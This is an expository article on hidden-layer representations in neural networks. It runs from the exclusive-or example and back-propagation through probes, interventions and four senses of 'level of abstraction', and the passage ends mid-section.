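# Hidden-layer representations in neural networks: levels of abstraction and the separation of internal representations

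## Hidden layers and internal representations

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The input may be the pixels of a photograph and the output a score for each of a thousand kinds of object, or the input may be a stretch of text and the output a probability for every word that could come next. The input layer holds the first set of numbers, the output layer holds the last, and any layer between them is a hidden layer. People choose how many layers a network has and how many units each one has, but training on examples determines what the hidden units respond to, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

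Every unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, a number specific to that connection, and adds up the products. The simplest kind of unit outputs 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Positive weights push the output towards 1 and negative weights towards 0. Most later networks use a bias instead of a threshold. The bias is a constant that the unit adds to the sum, and it has the same effect as a threshold of the opposite sign. Most also replace the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a more gradual function.

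When an input passes through the network, each unit in a hidden layer takes a value. The ordered list of those values is the input's internal representation in that layer. If the units output only 0 or 1, the list is usually called a code. A network with ten hidden layers has ten internal representations of each input.

These lists are easier to compare geometrically. If each unit in the layer has its own axis, each internal representation is a point in the resulting space, called the layer's activation space. Two classes of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them. This boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane, in higher dimensions. The points where a threshold unit's sum equals its threshold form such a boundary, and the unit outputs 1 on one side of it and 0 on the other. A single threshold unit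 can therefore tell two classes apart only if they are linearly separable in the unit's inputs.

### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a very small task that fails this condition. It has two binary inputs, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams use it to show what hidden units are for in their 1986 book chapter, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. They observe that a network without hidden units maps similar inputs to similar outputs. This is often useful because it lets the network respond sensibly to new inputs. But in exclusive-or, the inputs that have the least in common, such as 00 and 11, need the same output.

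No single threshold unit can do the task. Suppose one could, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. Input 00 gives a sum of 0 and must produce output 0, so θ is at least 0. Inputs 10 and 01 must produce output 1, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ. Then w₁ + w₂, the sum for input 11, is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative. Input 11 therefore turns the unit on, but the task requires it to be off. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square with the two classes on opposite diagonals, and no straight line separates the two classes.

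The chapter's solution is to add one hidden unit. Both inputs connect to it with weight 1, and its threshold is 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. Both inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weight 1. The hidden unit connects to the output unit with weight −2, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit h | Sum at output unit, x₁ + x₂ − 2h | Output | Point (x₁, x₂, h) |
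|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |

Rumelhart and colleagues remark that the hidden unit acts as one more input to the output unit. The points that the output unit has to classify, listed in the last column of the table, therefore have three coordinates. Three corners of the square stay at height 0, while the corner 11 moves up to height 1. The plane x₁ + x₂ − 2h = 0.5 then separates the two inputs that require an output of 1 from the two that require a 0, so the task has become linearly separable.

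The Hamming distance between two binary codes is the number of positions in which they differ. After the recoding, 000 and 111 belong to the same class but differ in all three positions, while 000 and 010 belong to different classes but differ in only one. So linear separability does not require the members of a class to lie close together. The network also needs the direct connections from the inputs to the output. The hidden unit h is 0 for three of the four inputs, and those three do not all need the same output, so the network could not compute exclusive-or from h alone. Without direct connections, exclusive-or takes two hidden units.

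All of this was known before 1986. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had analysed the limits of networks without hidden units in 1969. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list those results among the causes of a temporary decline in the field. Minsky and Papert also knew that, with enough hidden units, some recoding of the inputs will always support whatever mapping the task requires, but the field lacked a dependable way to find the weights.

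### How training sets the hidden units

Networks without hidden units already had a learning rule that was guaranteed to find a solution whenever one existed. The rule compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights accordingly. Hidden units have no correct answer to compare with, because the task specifies only what the output units should do.

Error propagation, now usually called back-propagation, gets round this by working out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error at the output. It needs units whose output changes gradually, because a threshold unit has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the unit's sum plus its bias. In a forward pass, the network computes its output layer by layer. Each output unit then gets an error signal, which is the target minus the actual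 output, multiplied by the slope of the unit's curve at that point. In a backward pass, the network computes an error signal for each hidden unit. It multiplies the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the hidden unit's own slope. It repeats this for each hidden layer, working down from the output. Each weight then changes by a small constant, the learning rate, times the error signal of the receiving unit, times the output of the sending unit. Repeated over many examples, these changes reduce the total error. In their letter to *Nature*, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the three wrote that settling when the hidden units should be active "amounts to deciding what these units should represent". This is because the weights into a hidden unit determine which inputs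 turn it on, and therefore what its activity indicates to the layers above. Earlier networks also had intermediate units, but people had fixed their incoming weights by hand, so the three did not count those as learned representations.

Different internal representations can solve exclusive-or. In one run that the chapter describes, training reached a solution after 558 sweeps through the four inputs. The hidden unit in that network came on when neither input was on, whereas the hand-designed one comes on when both are, and neither is better suited to the task. Training can also fail, because the procedure only ever reduces the error and can stop at a local minimum where the error is not the lowest possible. Rumelhart and colleagues report two such failures in hundreds of runs on exclusive-or, both in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections.

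Parity is a version of the same task with more inputs. The output should be 1 when an odd number of inputs are on, so changing any single digit changes the answer. The chapter describes a network with four inputs and four hidden units that solved it after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible inputs. The number of hidden units that came on equaled the number of zeros in the input, and which ones came on depended only on that number. The hidden layer had therefore reduced sixteen inputs to five codes, keeping the count but not the positions, which are irrelevant to parity. Nobody had programmed the network to count, and the researchers report that they had not thought of this solution before they ran the test. Some other hidden units from 1986 were as easy to interpret, including some in a network trained on two family trees. But the chapter warns that most single units have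 no simple interpretation, and that usually the pattern across the whole layer matters.

Networks have become much larger since then, but people still specify how a model learns and not what it learns, as Barez and colleagues put it.

### Layers for images and text

In the networks described so far, a hidden unit can receive every input. This is inefficient for images, because a shape can appear anywhere and the network would have to learn it separately in each position. The standard solution already appears in the 1986 chapter, where Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to tell a block letter T from a block letter C in any position and in four orientations. They arranged the hidden units in a grid, connected each one to a 3×3 patch of the image, and made them all share the same nine weights, so whatever the units learned in one part of the image also applied in every other part.

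A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum at every position. This operation, called convolution, produces a map of where the kernel's pattern occurs. A layer normally has many kernels and so produces many maps. The stride is the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. Pooling layers often follow, and they keep a single number, usually the largest, from each small window of a map, say 2×2. Pooling shrinks the map and discards the exact position of the pattern within the window.

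The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it. In a stack of 3×3 convolutions with a stride of 1, each first-layer unit depends on a patch 3 pixels across. A second-layer unit depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer units, whose patches lie one pixel apart, so its receptive field is 5 pixels across. Each further layer adds one pixel on each side, so the receptive field after n layers is 2n + 1 pixels across. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG image classifiers, gives the cases of two layers (5 pixels) and three (7).

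At that rate a network would need more than a hundred layers to cover an ordinary photograph. Pooling makes receptive fields grow faster, because once a map has shrunk by half, a step of one position on it corresponds to two pixels of the image. In general, a layer with a kernel k positions wide adds (k − 1) × j pixels, where j is the product of all the strides below it. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) works through this rule for a network that plays video games. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) tabulates the receptive fields of a VGG network with thirteen convolutional layers and pooling after every two or three. Units in the last of these layers have receptive fields 196 pixels across, whereas the formula gives 27 without pooling. These figures are upper limits. The area that contributes meaningfully to a unit is typically much smaller,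 according to work cited in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a study of medical images.

Very deep networks also need skip connections. A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output, so an input h becomes h + f(h), where f is the function the layer computes. The direct connections in the exclusive-or network are an early relative. They also let the input bypass the hidden unit, but the output unit weights the input and the hidden unit's output separately. With the addition, information moving up the network and the error signal moving down both have a path that no layer alters, as the Kimi Team (2026) explain in *Attention Residuals*. This is a large part of why networks with dozens of layers can be trained.

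The transformer, the design behind current language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each. Each layer adds to that vector the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. At any depth, the running vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the information a layer adds stays in the vector until a later layer removes it.

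The running vector of a large model is a point in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI gives its larger model 61 layers, each of which takes in a vector of 7,168 numbers. Some models no longer compute the running vector as a plain sum, so describing it as "what the layers so far have added" is only an approximation for them. DeepSeek's model keeps four such vectors for every token and mixes them between layers. *Attention Residuals* replaces the sum with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights, and Kimi has built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 on that scheme.

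Researchers ask two questions about hidden layers. The first is which properties of the input a layer encodes, and whether these become more abstract with depth. The second is how to represent inputs that need different outputs so that the next layer can separate them. Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other. The hidden unit in the exclusive-or network has a clear meaning, "both inputs are on", but does not separate the classes by itself. Minsky and Papert's result guarantees that some hidden layer can separate any given classes, but does not specify what a single unit in that layer would represent.

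## What it means for a hidden layer to encode something

When researchers write that a hidden layer encodes a property of the input, such as whether a letter stands for a vowel, they may mean any of three things. The first is that the information is present. Inputs that differ in the property have different internal representations, so anyone who knew all the representations could work out the property. The second is that the property is easy to read out, usually by comparing one weighted sum of the layer's activities with a threshold. The third is that the network uses the information, so its output would change if the layer's activity indicated a different value.

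Exclusive-or shows that information can be present without being simple to read out. The two inputs together determine the answer, but no straight line separates the classes. The same thing happens in hidden layers. Chan (1991) trained networks to reproduce their input after squeezing it through two hidden units. When each input pattern had a single active unit, the internal representations settled roughly on a circle, where a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. When Chan instead used five patterns with two of four units active, four of the representations stayed on the circle and the fifth landed in the centre. The layer still preserves which pattern came in, because the five representations differ, but no line can separate the central point from the four around it. The network still worked because each output unit only had to split the five patterns into two groups.

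Information can also be readable without being used. If we add a hidden unit to the exclusive-or network from the previous section that copies the first input and has a weight of 0 to the output, the first input can be read perfectly from this unit, but changing the unit's activity doesn't affect the output. A network can also use information that isn't simple to read from a layer, because later layers can recode what they receive, as the original hidden unit did in that network.

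### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, gave a network facts about two families, one English and one Italian. Each family had 12 members, and the two family trees had the same shape. The trees contain 12 types of relationship, such as father and niece, and yield 104 possible facts, each linking a person and a relationship to the correct relative or relatives. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to turn on the output units for the correct relatives. It had 24 input units for the people and 12 for the relationships, and each group fed its own set of six hidden units. Two more hidden layers, of 12 and six units, led to the 24 outputs.

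Each person had a separate input unit, so any similarities among their representations had to come from training. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 combinations, Hinton examined the weights into the six person units. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English from Italian people. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so English people had nearly the same representations as their Italian counterparts. No unit encoded the person's sex. Hinton explains that the task did not require it, because the relationship determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female), and one of the six relationship units served only to predict it.

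Hinton ran the whole procedure twice, starting from different random weights. One network got all four held-out combinations right and the other got three. The *Nature* letter by Rumelhart and colleagues mentions only the perfect score. Eight test cases across the two runs are very few, but they were hard to get right by accident. In training, the person in each held-out question had never appeared with the correct answer and had appeared with other answers, so a method relying on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have tended to give wrong answers. In every test case the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, as expected if the two trees shared a code.

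This is good evidence that generation and branch could be read from single units, and indirect evidence that the network used them. Hinton proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active rather than saying that the unit means "old", which avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means.

### NETtalk and cluster trees

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, had too many weights to examine one by one. As Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, it took seven letters at a time as input and had 80 hidden units and an output layer that specified the sound of the middle letter. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. One responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore averaged the hidden activity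 for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and applied cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the most similar items until a tree connects them all. The top division of the tree separated vowels from consonants. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with completely different weights, and the researchers could not find units with the same function in different networks. The three trees, however, were nearly the same.

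In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) used a version of the network with one output unit per sound, so the output coding no longer contained any phonetics. Clustering the average representations of 48 sounds again separated vowels from consonants, with two exceptions. Rosenberg then ran a factor analysis on ten of the vowels, looking for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated ones. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. Rosenberg could use them to predict how far forward and how high the tongue sits for each vowel, with a correlation of 0.96 in both cases.

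The hidden layer's map of the vowels reflected how people form them, but most of that map was already in the input, because similar vowels have similar spellings. Rosenberg applied the same analysis to a table of how often each vowel is spelled with each letter, with no network involved. The spellings alone predicted the tongue's position from front to back with a correlation of 0.95, and its height with a correlation of 0.79. The hidden layer fit height better than the spellings did, and its own processing may explain the improvement, since Rosenberg thought that predicting height might take information from several letters.

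Cluster trees can also mislead. In *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, Bullinaria (1994) trained a descendant of NETtalk with 300 hidden units. The network pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly, yet the tree of its representations placed "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", as if it had learned the rules but not the exceptions. The average representations of the main letter-sound pairings were all about equally far apart, with a mean distance of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so small differences decided the order of joining. Points in a space with hundreds of dimensions tend to spread out in this way. The network also never computes these distances, because its output units use weighted sums.

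Hierarchical clustering produces a tree even when the data have no hierarchy. McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe point out that a revealing tree can fit data whose categories cut across one another just as well as data with a real hierarchy. In Hinton's families, for example, both nationalities include every generation, so a tree has to put either nationality or generation at the top.

### Strongly and weakly represented features

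Another common way to look at a layer is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in activation space along which the representations vary most. The first two directions can be used to plot the representations in two dimensions. In Bullinaria's network, the first three components accounted for only about 10%, 8% and 7% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot left out most of it.

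An analysis of a hidden layer can leave out features that matter as much to the network as the ones it shows. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The network reported both perfectly on inputs it had not seen, and the two features had equal roles, since each determined one output.

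Lampinen and colleagues measure how strongly a layer represents a feature by using linear regression to predict every unit's activity from the feature's value, then calculating the proportion of the layer's total variance that the prediction explains. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one, so someone who saw only that plot would conclude that the network was doing something very simple.

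The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to come from the many ways to build a parity from simpler pieces. When they trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, not just the parity, the gap disappeared. Other incidental details had similar effects. Features that were more common in the training data, or that a transformer had to report earlier in its output, tended to take up more variance, although some combinations of architecture and task reversed the bias. The researchers confirmed in some of their networks that the representations affect the corresponding outputs, so even a weakly represented feature can affect what the network outputs.

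*Representation biases* (2025) discusses these results and cites work that found similar biases in larger models with more natural training data. It agrees that the order of learning does not fully explain the biases, and adds that all the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, which is not true of nonlinear features. A method that ranks features by variance will therefore tend to favour simple features, regardless of how the network uses them.

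### Weighing activity by its effect on the output

These methods look at a hidden unit's activity and ignore the weight on its outgoing connection. A very active unit has little effect if that weight is close to zero, and a large weight has no effect while the unit is off. In 1989 Dennis Sanger proposed contribution analysis, which multiplies the two. Shultz and Elman (1994), in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, give the definition as a product of three terms:

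contribution = outgoing weight × activity of the sending unit × sign of the target

The sign is +1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off, so a positive contribution pushes the output towards the right answer. In the exclusive-or network, the output should be off for the input 11. Each input unit has a weight of 1 and an activity of 1, so it contributes −1. The hidden unit has a weight of −2 and contributes +2, which cancels the contributions of the two inputs. The threshold then keeps the output off. For the input 01, the hidden unit is off and contributes nothing.

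Shultz and Elman needed the method because they worked with networks in which inputs also connect directly to the outputs, so the hidden activity accounts for only part of the output. They trained three networks to judge whether the sum of two digits was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. Principal component analysis of the contributions showed that the hidden unit mainly separated "equal" from "unequal". It did not have to do the addition, since every unit already sums its inputs.

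Their results were less clear on a harder task, in which the networks had to tell which of two interlocking spirals a point lay on. The networks classified all 194 training points correctly, but the analysis did not separate the spirals. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, attributed this to the earlier analysis having rescaled every contribution to the same variance, which removed the differences in weights that the contributions were meant to capture. Without the rescaling, and without the sign of the target, two components separated the spirals except for 11 of the 97 points on each. Two seemingly reasonable analyses of the same kind of network can therefore disagree about whether a distinction is visible in it.

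### Single units or directions

Hinton assigned meanings to single units, while Sejnowski and Rosenberg found meaning only in patterns across many units. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) calls the first approach "one node/one concept" when people build the assignments into a network by hand. Elman objects that a fixed number of units suits language badly because a sentence can contain any number of subjects and objects. Elman's networks learned to predict the next word. Their hidden layers came to group words into nouns and verbs, and nouns into animate and inanimate, although the words' input codes contained no information about these categories.

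A direction in activation space can also encode something. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. The exclusive-or network contains both kinds of encoding. One coordinate, h, encodes whether both inputs are on, while the answer to the task is x₁ + x₂ − 2h, which no single coordinate provides.

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning in a hidden layer lies in its activation space as a whole and not in individual units. Researchers usually interpreted a unit in an image classifier by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and for random directions in the same layer. The images for random directions also had recognisable things in common,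 and the researchers could not tell these sets of images from the sets for single units.

Their evidence was their own impression of small sets of images. David Bau and colleagues responded in *Network Dissection* (2017) by comparing the areas of an image where each unit was active with areas that people had labelled as particular objects, parts, textures or colours, and counting the units that matched a label. They then rotated the layer's axes at random. A rotation keeps all the layer's information and doesn't change what a weighted sum of its units can compute, so the count should have stayed the same if units were no different from random directions, but it fell substantially. A plausible reason is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives the axes a role in the computation that other directions do not have.

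This shows that units are better than random directions, but some other set of directions may be better still. Many units respond to several unrelated things, and a later section describes the idea that a layer stores more features than it has units, along overlapping directions. Cluster trees cannot show which set of directions is best, because rotating the axes leaves every distance unchanged.

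### Probes and their controls

A probe tests whether a property can be read from a layer's activities. Researchers keep the network fixed and record the layer's activities for many inputs with known labels, such as the part of speech of each word. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activities and test it on unseen examples. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activities, so it learns one direction per label. Researchers often compare probe accuracy across layers to trace a network's progress from one layer to the next, as a later section discusses.

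Because a probe is itself trained, it can separate two groups of inputs even when the layer does not encode the distinction between them. Bullinaria met this problem before the term "probe" was in general use. He looked for the direction in the 300-unit layer that best separated words with a long "i", such as "pint", from words with a short one. With 160 examples the separation was perfect, but it was also perfect when he assigned the same words to two groups at random, because a hyperplane can divide a set of points in almost any way when there are more dimensions than points. Bullinaria's later chapter, *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, compares such fitted directions with the one the network itself uses, which in a network with one hidden layer can be read from the output weights. A direction adjusted to sort all 14,766 test words and non-words correctly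 was 63 degrees away from the network's own. In a network with only 30 hidden units the angle was 3 degrees, and the random groups could no longer be separated. Testing random groups therefore helped show when a fitted direction should not be trusted.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang turned this idea into a standard procedure in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Hewitt and Liang tested the two layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Probes with their own hidden layers did well on both tasks, so their selectivity was low, while linear probes were more selective. Probes on ELMo's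 first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of speech, but those on the second were much more selective, which makes it hard to say which layer represents parts of speech better.

The structure a probe finds may already be in the input, as Rosenberg discovered, and control tasks do not address this problem. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses it by measuring how much a layer adds to a baseline, such as the word by itself. One probe receives the baseline and the layer's activities, another receives only the baseline, and the difference in their performance measures what the layer makes newly available. An untrained network is another useful comparison. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of a network with random weights, which had not learned to do anything with that feature.

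### Changing the activity

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change the hidden layer's activity and see how the output changes. They can switch a unit off, replace its activity with the value it had for a different input, or shift the whole representation along a direction found with a probe.

The oldest interventions are crude. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount between -0.5 and 0.5 to every weight of NETtalk, and its performance hardly changed. Bullinaria shrank all the weights of his reading network by the same factor. The network first mispronounced the words closest to the border between two sounds. These were mostly rare exceptions, which it pronounced as if they were regular. This result confirmed a prediction based on the layer's geometry, so it is more informative than damage alone.

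If switching off a unit changes nothing, the network may still have been using it, because other units can make up for the loss. Bullinaria calculated the proportion of inputs for which removing just one connection could reverse the output. In one simple model, this proportion fell from 100% in the smallest networks that could learn the task to zero in networks with more than about 150 hidden units. A change in the output can also mislead, because a large enough intervention may produce activity that no real input causes, and the network's reaction to it may reveal little about its normal operation.

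A more precise experiment used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal ones. They then trained probes to read from its activities whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, and probes with a hidden layer did well. The researchers then altered the activities until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour, and let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions that no legal game can reach. A probe alone could not have shown that the network used the board information to predict moves, since it would have been just as accurate if the network had not used it.

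In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well on the same network if they are trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The players alternate, so a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of "mine or yours" and "whose turn it is". Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong property, colour. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks simple structure.

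### When a pattern counts as a representation

Philosophers have asked what it takes, besides correlation, for a pattern of activity to represent something. Harding proposed three criteria for language models in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023). Two of them, as restated in *Representation in large language models* (2025), are that the pattern must bear information about a property and that the system must use that information to perform its task. The third, as summarised in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), is that the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. For example, if a pattern in NETtalk that normally indicates a vowel appeared for a consonant, and the network pronounced a vowel as a result, the pattern would have misrepresented the letter.

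Each criterion has met an objection. Information is very common: smoke carries information about fire, in the traditional example that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) repeats, and the random network in the experiment of Lampinen and colleagues carried information about its input. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also points out a more technical problem. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which would leave no room for misrepresentation. A statistical notion of information avoids this problem, since a pattern can be a reliable sign of vowels in general and still be wrong about a particular letter, but it also counts every accidental correlation as information, and the requirement of use is needed to exclude those.

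The objection to the criterion of use is that it ties representation to a task, so the same pattern might count as representing a property when the network does one thing but not when it does another. *Representation in large language models* accepts this for Harding's practical purposes but not in a general theory. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also raises the practical difficulty that use is hard to check when nobody knows the overall algorithm the pattern is part of. The Othello experiment was convincing partly because the rules of the game specify which moves are legal on each board.

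Harding defends the third criterion by arguing that if representing the world correctly explains why a system succeeds, then misrepresenting it should explain why the system fails. *Representation in large language models* counters that neither correct representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for whether something is a representation should not include the possibility of error. This dispute is about the definition, and the experiments are the same under either view. When Li and colleagues altered the network's activities to flip a disc, the layer indicated a board that the moves had not produced, and the network then made moves that fit that board.

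## Four meanings of "level of abstraction"

Researchers commonly describe the deeper layers of a network as more abstract than the earlier ones. *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) gives an influential version of this claim, with the example of an image whose raw pixels are transformed into edges, then local shapes, then parts of objects, and finally a category such as MAN. It describes higher levels as more abstract because their connection to what the senses receive is more remote and passes through intermediate abstractions. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) says more cautiously that deep networks "can potentially lead to" more abstract features. It explains "abstract" as further removed from the data and adds that most local changes to the input leave abstract concepts unaffected. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*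 (2011) likewise describes deeper features as often more abstract and generally more invariant.

These statements combine three ideas: features built from other features, representations that ignore detail, and categories that people use. Work on causal abstraction has added a fourth, a simpler description of the network's computation. The four often occur together, but they are tested differently, and a layer can be abstract in one sense and not in another.

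### Composition

In the first sense, a feature is more abstract if more steps of computation lie between it and the input. The summary of *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* defines levels of abstraction this way, as compositions of lower-level features. We can measure a feature's depth by drawing the network as a graph with one node per operation and counting the operations on the longest path from an input to the feature. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden unit is at depth 1 and the output unit is at depth 2.

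The count depends on what we allow as a single operation. If one node could compute exclusive-or by itself, the same task would have depth 1. Bengio and colleagues note that such choices change the depth of a circuit only by a constant factor, and that some functions need exponentially more units when the network is too shallow. A network has the same compositional depth with random weights as it does after training, so we can't tell from this depth what a feature responds to.

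### Invariance

A representation is invariant to a change in the input if the change leaves it the same. If f(x) is the internal representation of input x, and T is a change such as moving an object ten pixels to the left, then invariance means f(T(x)) = f(x). In practice, researchers apply the change to many inputs and measure how far the representations move. They must also check that the representation still varies with something that matters, because a unit whose weights are all zero is invariant to everything.

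Parity shows that a unit can involve more composition and still be less invariant. An output unit that computes parity takes its input from a hidden layer, but its value changes whenever a single digit of the network's input changes. The hidden layer of the 1986 parity network is closer to the input and more invariant, since it keeps the number of active inputs and ignores their positions. Pooling the raw pixels of an image would also give some invariance to position after a single operation.

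### Semantic level

In the third sense, a representation is more abstract the closer it is to human categories. Bengio points out that two images of men can be very far apart when compared pixel by pixel, and that the images to which the label MAN applies form a convoluted region of pixel space that may be disconnected. A feature can also be abstract in this sense without being a category, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.

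Researchers test for this kind of abstraction by comparing the network's representations with labels that people supply. They can train a probe to predict the labels, or compare the areas where a unit is active with areas that people have marked, as in *Network Dissection*. Both methods can find only the categories that someone thought to include. Bengio concedes that we do not know in advance what the right intermediate representations are, although the concepts in our language may help us guess the highest-level ones.

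A human category can be close to the input. NETtalk's single hidden layer contained a unit that responded only to vowels. Conversely, the parity of four particular digits, which Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks to report, takes several steps to compute but corresponds to no everyday concept.

### Causal abstraction

The fourth sense is about the relation between a whole network and a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start by treating both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention overrides one or more of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at 1. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if there is a translation τ from network states to algorithm states, and a matching ω of network interventions to algorithm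 interventions, such that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every network intervention i that ω covers. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and run that, and the answer must be the same.

Their example is a task from psychology in which one must decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where each pair's relation is either "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm first judges each pair and then compares the judgements. A simplified version of their network takes four binary inputs and has four hidden units in its first layer: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and h₃ and h₄ defined likewise for x₃ and x₄. Two units in the next layer compute g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂). The output is g₁ + g₂, which is 0 if the relations match and 1 if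 they do not.

The units h₁ and h₂ are equal only when the first two inputs are equal, so together they should correspond to the algorithm's comparison of the first pair. To test this, we run the network on one input, called the base, but replace h₁ and h₂ with the values they have for another input, called the source.

| Run | Inputs x₁ to x₄ | h₁ to h₄ | g₁, g₂ | Output | Algorithm's judgements |
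|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | same, different: no match |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | different, same: no match |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | different, different: match |

The swap changes the network's output exactly as it changes the algorithm's. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

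The example also shows how causal abstraction differs from invariance. The pair (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0) for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the inputs (0, 1), so the layer preserves which input is 1, a detail that the algorithm doesn't use. The hidden unit from the previous section that copied an input but had a weight of 0 to the output would pass a test for a human-readable feature but fail a test for causal abstraction.

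Every network is trivially an abstraction of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, so the algorithm must be simpler than the network to be useful. Agreement under interventions is also not enough to locate the algorithm's variables in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that locating them requires a constructive abstraction, which assigns a separate group of network variables to each variable of the algorithm, as we did with h₁ and h₂.

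Trained networks rarely have such neat groups of units. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the pairs task, no grouping of single units matched the algorithm, but they found a match after rotating the activation space. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent, adjusting the rotation until swapping some of the new coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

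### The argument from depth to abstraction

There is an informal argument that deeper layers are more abstract. Each layer depends only on the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information about the input than that layer does. Training removes information the task does not need. Deeper layers therefore contain less irrelevant detail, which makes them more abstract.

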